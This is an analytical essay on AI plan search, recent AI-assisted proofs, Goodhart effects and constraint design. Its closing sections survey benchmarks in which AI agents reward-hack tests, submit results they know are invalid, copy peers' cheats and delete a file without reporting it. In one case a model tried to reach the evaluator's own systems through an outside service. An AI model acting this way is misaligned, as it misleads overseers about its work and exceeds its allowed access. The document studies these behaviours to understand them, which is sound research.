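Chess meets two of Barnett and Gillen's conditions for a hard task, since its rules define success by the result and few possible plans succeed. It doesn't meet the third, because its obstacles are all of a familiar kind. The rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games before it faces a serious opponent, which is ideal for learned heuristics. A scientist, by contrast, may get only one attempt at a problem, using methods that didn't exist a year earlier.

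But chess also makes search look more useful than it is in science. A computer can work out the exact position after any move almost instantly, so it can search thousands of lines without getting the rules wrong. Scientists have no such simulator for a living cell or a new alloy, so they have to rely on slow experiments or imperfect models, such as one that overestimates the strength of a rocket's metal.

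*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested search and trained networks in a card game where players can't see all the cards. A search that dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulation won only 26% of its games against an expert opponent, while a search that could see them won up to 85%. Trained networks, which chose a move in less than a thousandth of a second, beat the search that couldn't see the hidden cards about two times in three.

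We can't infer from chess and Go ratings whether heuristics or search would contribute more to research, because science lacks both the practice that improves heuristics and the simulator that search uses. Research results are also harder to score. Every finished game has a clear result that can be used to train a value estimate, whereas a research programme may run for years before anyone knows whether it was worth starting. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design good value estimates even for general conversation. Formal mathematics is closer to chess in this respect because its proofs can be checked.

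## How did AI systems solve open problems, and did they search over plans?

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems solved many problems that people had failed to solve, most of them in mathematics and computer science. These results test premises 2 and 3 better than chess does, because nobody could train a system on answers that didn't exist yet. To interpret the results, we need to know what each system generated and compared, what scored the candidates, and how much of the planning people did. The laboratories have explained some systems in detail and others hardly at all.

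### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is one of the best documented. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that runs any new version and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
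2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. If the version looks promising, it goes into the database, and later prompts can build on it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If each four-by-four matrix is split into four two-by-two blocks, Strassen's method can be used twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. It did this by searching for improvements to a program that itself searches for such methods.

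AlphaEvolve's method is very close to plan search, except that it runs each candidate instead of predicting the result. It also depends on learned heuristics, since a language model selects which changes to try. Novikov and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. Results got worse when every prompt started from the original program and ignored earlier successes, and when only a small language model suggested the changes. The language model and the search both mattered, as the network and the search did in AlphaGo Zero.

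Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A simulator scored each version of the rule on past workloads. The winning rule was a short piece of readable code, and it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The search produced this useful result without needing anything outside the simulator. This supports the objection to premise 1 that people can define technical problems without mentioning the real future, at least when engineers can isolate and test one part of a larger system.

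AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write an automatic scoring program. People also chose the problems and decided what would count as progress. AlphaEvolve did search, but only over programs for a task that people had already isolated.

### Agents that manage the search themselves

AlphaEvolve's loop is an ordinary program that its designers wrote. Later systems leave more of the management to the language models.

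In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a quantity in them becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, confirmed it. The Next Web reported that the run took 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of work for a single agent. These figures measure the size of the effort but don't show how the agents divided the work or decided which attempts to abandon.

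Anthropic reports that a team of agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in a little under two weeks, writing about six billion tokens of output. The agents worked through a graph of smaller theorems, each described in ordinary language so that other agents could find and reuse it. Barnett and Gillen had named proving Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a hard task, but these agents had an easier job than Andrew Wiles, who first proved it, because his proof already provided the high-level plan, which their graph closely followed.

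In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude did more of the research itself and proved a new partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude then had other agents review the proof, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result had already been published. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. In the paper, Claude (2026) takes credit for the argument and its verification but says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation.

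A model could check for counterexamples because it expects this to catch mistakes before publication, or it could do so out of habit. Training that rewards correct proofs would reinforce a routine of reviewing, searching for counterexamples and starting again, and a model could follow that routine without comparing it with other plans. Claude's behavior fits both explanations, as does that of the more flexible digger wasp.

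### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how quickly any computer program can solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has $n$ variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is false". The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings means checking up to $2^n$ of them.

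Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains what the models disproved. The hypothesis held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Cleverness could make $c$ smaller, but only down to some fixed limit. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, is at most

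$$2^{O(r n)}, \quad \text{where } r = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

The fraction $r$ replaces the constant $c$. As $n$ grows, $r$ shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. It doesn't fall to 0.13 until there are $2^{10{,}000}$ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method people use for such puzzles. The discovery is a theorem about what is possible, so it can be correct even if the algorithm is never useful in practice.

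Little is public about how either model found its algorithm. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model might have compared many approaches, or it might have used a learned heuristic, like the policy network in AlphaGo Zero, to choose which one to try first.

More is known about how the proof was checked. OpenAI published a Lean proof with a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed argument. Within days, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, could follow the model's discovery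 well enough to post follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible bound.

OpenAI had released a much larger set of results earlier that month. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counted 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. If those 372 are all the problems it solved, it failed on more than 3,300 others.

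A company that wants impressive theorems can try thousands of problems and publish the successes. Someone running a hard project can't be selective in this way, because they have to overcome whatever obstacles turn up. If a project faced three independent obstacles, with a 10% chance of overcoming each, it would get past all three about once in a thousand attempts. A high count of solved problems is therefore weak evidence about success on long projects.

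### The Riemann hypothesis

That objection applies much less to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had singled it out long before AI could attempt it. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use the locations of these zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude.

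Alpöge has described how he and Claude shared the work. The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis for a different setting called function fields. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times over that a function is zero at a point. For example, $(x-1)^3$ is zero three times over at $x = 1$. If a non-zero polynomial of degree $D$ is zero at $N$ points, and at least $m$ times over at each, then

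$$N m \le D, \quad \text{so} \quad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

A larger $m$ gives a tighter limit on the number of points. But people usually test for multiplicity by differentiating the function, and Alpöge compares the equivalent step for the integers to differentiating whole numbers.

He planned to combine two ideas that had already worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the setting in which they might work again. Claude then proposed ways to carry out the plan, including a chain of *theta lifts*, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum with $X$ terms, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

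The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, with a lot of confusion and at least one definite change of approach, on 20 October. Alpöge admits that he does not know some of the mathematics well and that Claude was the expert there. So Alpöge supplied the first plan, and Claude increasingly decided how to continue.

Alpöge's account is mostly about the mathematical ideas. It doesn't establish whether Claude tried hundreds of chains before suggesting that one, or wrote it down almost at once because it resembled something in its training. The choice of $\sqrt{X}$ looks planned, but so does the move that a strong chess network picks in a single pass.

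Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because an ordinary text version would have been enormous and unreadable. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked its 17 million lines in about a day. They first checked that the code proved the right theorem, because a search that accepts any theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" could succeed by proving an easier statement. The volunteers put the official statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then tested every step.

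*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, which also found no errors. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing an explanation for human readers. His 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. A computer could therefore confirm the whole argument before any person understood all of it.

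### A biological hypothesis with no automatic checker

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In *Towards an AI Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to build a research assistant for subjects like this. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some copies of Google's Gemini model then propose hypotheses, others criticize them, and others combine or improve the best ones.

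The system ranks hypotheses in a tournament. A language model compares two at a time, often by simulating a scientific debate, and the winner gains Elo points, as in chess. The system then builds on the highest-rated hypotheses in the next round. This is another explicit search, but it ranks candidates by a language model's comparisons instead of a scoring program. Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This doesn't show that the ratings work equally well for questions nobody has answered.

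In one trial, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human experts reviewed its suggestions and chose a few to test. Some of the drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use. Many substances that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, so this result is still far from a cure.

In another trial, a group at Imperial College London asked the system how some pieces of parasitic DNA spread between different species of bacteria. The group had already found the answer by experiment but hadn't published it. These pieces of DNA build their own protective shells and pick up tails from various viruses, and the tails determine which bacteria they can enter. The system's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same. The scientists had given it some background and earlier research, so it had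 to connect published findings. They checked its hypothesis against their own experimental results.

Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for worrying more about science than about theorem-proving clearly apply here, since people had to judge the answers and the system had to model the real world. His point about designing experiments applies only partly, because people decided which experiments to run. The AI never had to respond to a contaminated sample or a late delivery, so this case tests only part of what Barnett and Gillen mean by a hard task.

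| Case | What the system searched | What checked the result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | An automatic score | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring program |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Little is public | Lean, then reviewers | Nothing towards the core algorithm, in Anthropic's case |
| Riemann hypothesis | Approaches and proofs, by a method that is mostly not public | Lean and independent proof checkers | Chose the first approach |
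| Co-scientist | Hypotheses | Laboratory experiments | Set the goal, chose what to test and ran the experiments |

### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a mathematician made of GPT-3-like parts would still need an outer program to direct its search. He compared this to AlphaZero, where a fixed routine decides which move to examine next. AlphaEvolve has such an outer program. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem also had an outer framework, but language models did much of the directing. When Claude tells other agents to look for counterexamples, a network does some of the job Yudkowsky gave to the outer program. He was right that these systems would need more than a single quick answer from a network, but a hand-written search routine turned out to be less necessary than he suggested.

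Yudkowsky also didn't expect a larger GPT, trained on text and human ratings, to design interesting new things before some other kind of AI ended the world. That exact claim hasn't been tested, because after training the models of 2026 on text, developers also gave them a great deal of reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before answering. His defenders can point to these changes, but developers made them to language models step by step, and he had seen no series of small steps by which a network could learn to investigate causes from text alone.

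His prediction about shallow systems is more doubtful. He suspected that AI trained by gradient descent, without much general intelligence, would not reach even the bottom of the human range in scientific research. Either current models have a good deal of general intelligence, or he set the limit too low. If they have it, general intelligence has arrived without the disaster he feared, though he never claimed that disaster would follow at once.

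The recent proofs are hard to call shallow, although some of the earlier ones relied on familiar methods. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known geometry problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Scientific American also reported that another OpenAI proof mostly combined and extended methods people had tried before. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected more such cases, in which a problem's reputation for difficulty had discouraged people from looking for an easy solution.

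In March 2026 Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a new link between two distant areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and adds that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet how much new mathematics it contains, but its use of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity looks more like a new link than a stored answer.

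Fortnow was similarly surprised. In 2022, he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs, and he did not imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself. He argued in 2025 that computers don't want anything, and nothing in the proofs contradicts that claim.

In 2022, a commenter in the online debate guessed that a safe system could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem is isolated from the rest of the world and a prover wouldn't need to know anything about the world. Claude has since helped to prove it, and no catastrophe followed. But Claude knows a great deal about the world and can also write essays and discuss psychology, so the problem's isolation can't be the whole explanation for why nothing went wrong.

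### Why mathematics doesn't settle the dispute

Ngo and Yudkowsky had both allowed that theorem-proving might be the safe case. Ngo thought an AI could far surpass people at mathematics without having goals about the real world, and Yudkowsky granted that a shallow prover might even prove the ABC conjecture. The new proofs don't refute Yudkowsky's view, since he had granted that such proofs were possible, but they don't confirm it either, because he had expected the safe prover to be narrow and developers used general models instead.

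The proofs are relevant to the first three premises. A new proof of a famous conjecture fits Barnett and Gillen's definition of a hard task fairly well, because success is defined by the result, very few sequences of steps lead to it, and the obstacles can require methods that don't exist yet. The systems whose makers have described them generated many candidates and kept the ones that scored well, which moderately supports premise 3. The support would be stronger if researchers had limited the search on these problems, as they did with chess, Go and AlphaEvolve, and the systems had then failed.

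Mathematics barely tests Premise 4. Lean could accept a proof that mathematicians would reject only if the proof exploited an error in the checker or in the statement of the theorem, and the volunteers looked for both. Any other argument that passes is a valid proof, however strange it looks. Mathematicians can safely accept 17 million lines they don't understand because they only want the proof to be correct. An engineer couldn't safely accept a nuclear reactor design they didn't understand, because passing every simulated test doesn't guarantee that the real reactor is safe.

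The Riemann hypothesis figured in this debate before anyone proved it. Williams cites a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment. The danger in Bostrom's story comes from what the AI does to get the proof, so a perfect proof checker would not prevent it. Claude did not behave like that, but it had no way to take over the solar system and did not need to. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do if seizing resources were both possible and the easiest way to succeed.

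The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he said includes making AI better at making AI. Before the proof, he wrote, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

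Others doubt that the ability will spread so far. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

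Yudkowsky's remark and the "chasm" both distinguish work that someone can test from work that nobody can, but they differ on how much this distinction matters. If the most consequential work is open-ended, as running a company or governing a country seems to be, AI could prove every famous conjecture and still do that work badly. Soares would expect this, because he thought AI would remain bad at long, surprising projects until it showed more of the persistence he calls wanting.

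Some goals in AI research are easier to test than others. A developer can measure within days whether a new training method raises a model's score on a programming test, and an AI can search for such methods much as AlphaEvolve searches for programs. But nobody has an equally good test for whether the resulting model will pursue the aims its developers intended.

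## Does plan search exploit gaps in its criteria however the system was trained?

The proof checker Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a search through proofs has next to nothing to exploit. Most criteria, though, are only estimates, such as a simulator's prediction of whether a rocket will fly or a reviewer's judgment of a research proposal. A search that compares many plans by such an estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. How much this matters depends on what the errors are like.

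### Picking the best of a million

Suppose every plan has a true value $V$, which is how good the designers would judge it to be if they understood it completely. The search can't see $V$. It has only a score that also contains an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent, and let each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any score is true value:

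$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 and is truly worth about 2.3. With a million plans, the largest draw averages about 4.86, so the best-scoring plan scores about 6.9 and is truly worth about 3.4.

The search rates its winner at twice its true value, however many plans it considers. But the winner still improves as the search grows, and it isn't drastically worse than the truly best of the million plans, which is worth about 4.9. If all errors behaved like this, premise 4 would mostly mean that the chosen plan turns out worse than expected.

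Bell curves make very large errors almost impossible, however. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, asked what happens without that protection. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.) An error is *heavy-tailed* if larger and larger values become rarer only slowly, more slowly than an exponential curve falls. Thomas and Kwa proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

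$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

In other words, plans with extremely high scores are no better on average than plans picked at random. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected true value instead grows without limit as the score rises.

If the true values still follow a bell curve but the errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, typical errors are only slightly larger than before. But about one plan in a thousand has an error above 22, and about one in a million has an error above 700.

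| Plans compared | Best score, normal error | True value of that plan | True value of the best-scoring plan, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a small amount of search improves the chosen plan, but the improvement disappears as the search grows much larger. The highest-scoring plan out of a million typically scores more than 800, and nearly all of that score is error. Designers who looked only at scores would think the largest search had worked best.

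A commenter on the post objected to the word "catastrophic", because a plan no better than average only puts the designers back where they started. A co-author replied that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses one skill while learning another, and pointed out that the true value can't fall below average in this model because the error is independent of it.

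That independence is the model's weakest assumption. Another commenter noted that smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones. An expert's opinion of a proposal usually reflects its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In such cases the features that raise the score may also make the plan harmful, so a strong search could do much worse than a random choice. The author who defended the word agreed that this kind of failure is probably more important overall, although the post wasn't meant to model it.

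Making a criterion more accurate can lead search to worse plans. Suppose plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the criterion is perfect for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the ordinary plans in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary plans with large positive errors, which are more common than excellent plans. As the score rises, the expected true value levels off at 1. (The commenter who proposed this example thought it would fall to 0.) If the criterion made errors of this size on every plan, the expected value would keep rising.

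Similar mathematics applies to training. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that when errors in the learned reward are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best trained model become arbitrarily useful. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. According to a comment under Thomas and Kwa's post, Cassidy Laidlaw later proved that a stricter measure of drift does bound the damage. But it also prevents the new model from becoming vastly more likely than the original to reach any particular result, so the method probably helps only if the original is already capable.

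So whether premise 4 holds for a particular search depends on the errors its criterion makes on extreme plans. These errors are hard to find because nobody has tried most extreme plans.

### Shallow and deep constraints

Designers can also forbid certain plans. Barnett and Gillen call a constraint *shallow* if it is easy to specify but fails when a system searches for ways around it. For example, a rule against actions that are recognizably killing would not stop a determined murderer, who would choose a method that isn't recognizable as killing. Broader rules leave fewer loopholes but also forbid useful plans.

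A shallow constraint becomes less reliable as the search gets larger, especially if breaking the constraint raises a plan's score. Suppose 1% of plans are forbidden and a filter catches 99.9% of those. A search through 1,000 plans will include about ten forbidden ones, with about a 1% chance that any get past the filter. In a search through a million plans, about 10,000 are forbidden and about ten get past. If those ten are otherwise ordinary, one of them will have the highest score in only about one in 100,000 searches. But if breaking the rule adds five points to a plan's score, then under the bell-curve model one of the ten will have the highest score more often than not.

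*Deep* constraints are harder to get around. Legal systems define murder by the outcome, the killer's intent, and what caused the death, which Barnett and Gillen consider far better than a list of forbidden actions. For manipulation, they suggest asking whether a person's beliefs became less true after they talked to the AI, or whether the person would be upset if they knew everything the AI knew. Such constraints are most naturally stated in terms of outcomes or what would happen under different circumstances.

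A deep constraint closes many loopholes at once, but to obey it, the AI has to predict what people will believe and which of their beliefs will be true. Those predictions are estimates and contain errors too, so a search can favour plans for which the errors happen to be large.

Barnett and Gillen say that a constraint has to withstand plans found by a creative search, not just chance events. They don't rule out constraints that good, and they deny that a capable agent must act "by any means necessary". Their case for premise 4 therefore depends heavily on premise 5.

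### Flawed rewards and flawed criteria

Premise 4 is about a finished system whose run-time search exploits a flaw in its own criterion. This is easy to confuse with training that exploits a flaw in the developers' reward. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes certain tests, and some of the tests are easy to fool. Training will strengthen whatever fools them, and the finished model may then fool tests out of habit, without comparing any plans.

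A system can learn the wrong thing without searching over plans. In one case, an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. In another, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right end of the level. Both cases support premise 5, but they aren't evidence for premise 4, because the classifier had no plans to choose from and the agent could have relied on a simple habit.

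How training could prevent an agent from cheating depends on why it cheats. If it cheats from habit, developers might have prevented this by rewarding better work. But when the cause is a wide search that scores plans by an imprecise criterion, better rewards help only if they make that criterion more precise.

Thomas and Kwa model optimization as keeping only the plans that score above a threshold, which describes search more closely than training. One commenter on their post argued that training changes a network in small steps and reaches some solutions much more easily than others. A reply cited 2022 work by Gao and colleagues, who compared reinforcement learning with picking the highest-scoring of many answers. According to the reply, the two methods benefited from optimizing a flawed reward, and then optimized it too far, at about the same relative rate. This is some evidence that training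 and search can do similar damage, but it doesn't show that a model trained on a flawed reward will run a search of its own.

### Does a mind search for whatever fools it?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating a mind as a search with an evaluator attached. In his example, developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train one component to propose plans and another to grade each plan by how many diamonds it expects the plan to produce. If the proposer's goal is the highest possible grade rather than diamonds, it has a reason to look for a plan that makes the grader report an absurd number of diamonds.

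Turner thinks a mind that values diamonds would work differently, because its values would help determine which plans it thinks of. He calls these values *shards*, meaning influences on its decisions that training strengthened in particular situations. Someone who loves their dog thinks of walks and food, because caring about the dog has taught them to. They don't search every possible plan for the one that would most convince them the dog is happy, which might involve being hypnotized and not having a dog at all.

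On this view, a mind's values affect both which plans it thinks of and how it rates them. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman would come up with different plans because years of caring about different things have taught them different facts and habits. A mind that can reflect on itself can also avoid situations that would corrupt its judgement, as a gambler might take a route home that doesn't pass the casino. Turner concludes that values don't have to rate every conceivable plan correctly, since no part of the mind is searching for plans that it would wrongly rate highly.

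In terms of the earlier calculation, Turner denies that the plans are a random sample. If an agent rarely thinks of plans with enormous errors, it will rarely choose one. It may also consider very few plans. With normal errors, the highest-scoring of three plans scores about 1.2 and is worth about 0.6, so the search can exploit errors only a little. But choosing among so few plans also gains little, so nearly all the quality of the final plan has to come from how the agent generates its ideas.

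The best reply, which a commenter made in the discussion of Turner's essays, starts from that last point. If an agent comes up with two or three excellent plans for curing a cancer, something has already separated them from an immense number of useless ones. Either training did this, by shaping the ideas the agent has, or the agent's values did. Either way, the selection may have been slightly wrong, and the agent may skilfully produce plans that serve slightly wrong values. If nothing selected strongly, the plans won't be good enough for a hard task. The commenter concludes that Turner has replaced the worry that the agent will trick its evaluator with the worry that its values aren't the ones its developers wanted.

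But the two worries are not equally serious. A huge search looks for the worst error anywhere in its criterion, while an agent that draws its ideas from its values is exposed mainly to errors in the kinds of plan it normally considers. People with somewhat different values often live together without disaster, but very few of them could survive an opponent who searched a million arguments for the one most likely to ruin them. So Turner's argument is a good objection to premise 4 as a claim about every mind that plans. It does not refute premise 5, and it makes the outcome depend on how wrong the values are.

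It also works less well the newer the problem is. When an agent can neither copy existing solutions nor practise easily, it may have to plan at length using an imperfect model of the world, and long planning tends to produce plans that exploit the model's weak points. Developers have strong reason to correct errors that make rockets crash, but less reason to correct errors that lead a designer to mislead safety inspectors, because the rocket may still fly well.

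### How often do agents cheat?

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the work, by exploiting a weakness in how the work is checked. Tests now measure how often AI agents do this.

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

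The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The figures are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but no plausible error would eliminate a difference that large.

These models differ in size, ability and design as well as training, so training may not explain all of the difference in cheating. A weak model may cheat because it can't do the task honestly, or avoid cheating only because it doesn't find the shortcut. A strong model may detect that it is being tested and cheat less than it would elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data, but a developer can still train models on similar situations.

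Comparing models that share a starting point partly separates the effects of ability and training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman gave both models the same multi-step tasks, such as processing data or speeding up a program, and recorded every command. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of task.

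Thaman also tested 11 other models from 2024 and 2025, and then tried harder versions of the tasks, which took more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged. Four of the 13 show the pattern:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
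| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, so ability at these tasks can't explain why only o3 cheated on the standard versions. The DeepSeek pair is better evidence about training, but the two models' later training differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero also solved slightly more tasks. Thaman therefore describes an association with reinforcement learning and doesn't claim to have isolated its effect.

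*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a compatible result from tests of hacking skill. More capable models did not try to cheat more or less often than others. AISI infers that the details of training substantially shape the behaviour. But every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. When a set-up mistake made a task impossible, one model kept trying, to the point of running code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems.

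These results show that training makes a considerable difference to how often systems exploit gaps in their criteria, but they are consistent with the claim that no training method in use has eliminated the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited no gaps on the standard tasks but did on the harder ones. Its increase was too small to mean much by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

### Is the cheating a product of search?

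Results on the harder tasks give some sign that agents weigh their options. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions, while the shortcuts took the same effort as before. A system that compares plans by effort and likely success should choose the shortcut more often in that case, as the models did. Thaman also found that 72% of the cheating episodes with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step of a chain of tasks, the first step whose result the agent couldn't check itself.

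Habit could explain much of this. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to give up on honest work after a certain number of failures, and longer tasks bring more failures. A model might also decide to cheat first and justify it afterward. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway.

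*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) bears more directly on Turner's claim. It reports 17 experiments on six leading models, including work with groups of agents. Among agents who knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those who first saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

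Nobody retrained these agents between the two conditions. Many of them may have avoided cheating only because they didn't think of it, or didn't think of a way that would work. That fits Turner's view that a mind's safety can depend on which plans occur to it. This kind of safety has a weakness, because a single message from another agent can supply the missing plan. The agents may instead have taken the earlier cheat as a sign of what the group does. The rejected cheats make this explanation less likely but don't exclude it.

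Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs and often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Instructions that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Closing the loopholes with stricter checks and less access to irrelevant files worked much better in Thaman's tests. These changes cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved about as many tasks as before.

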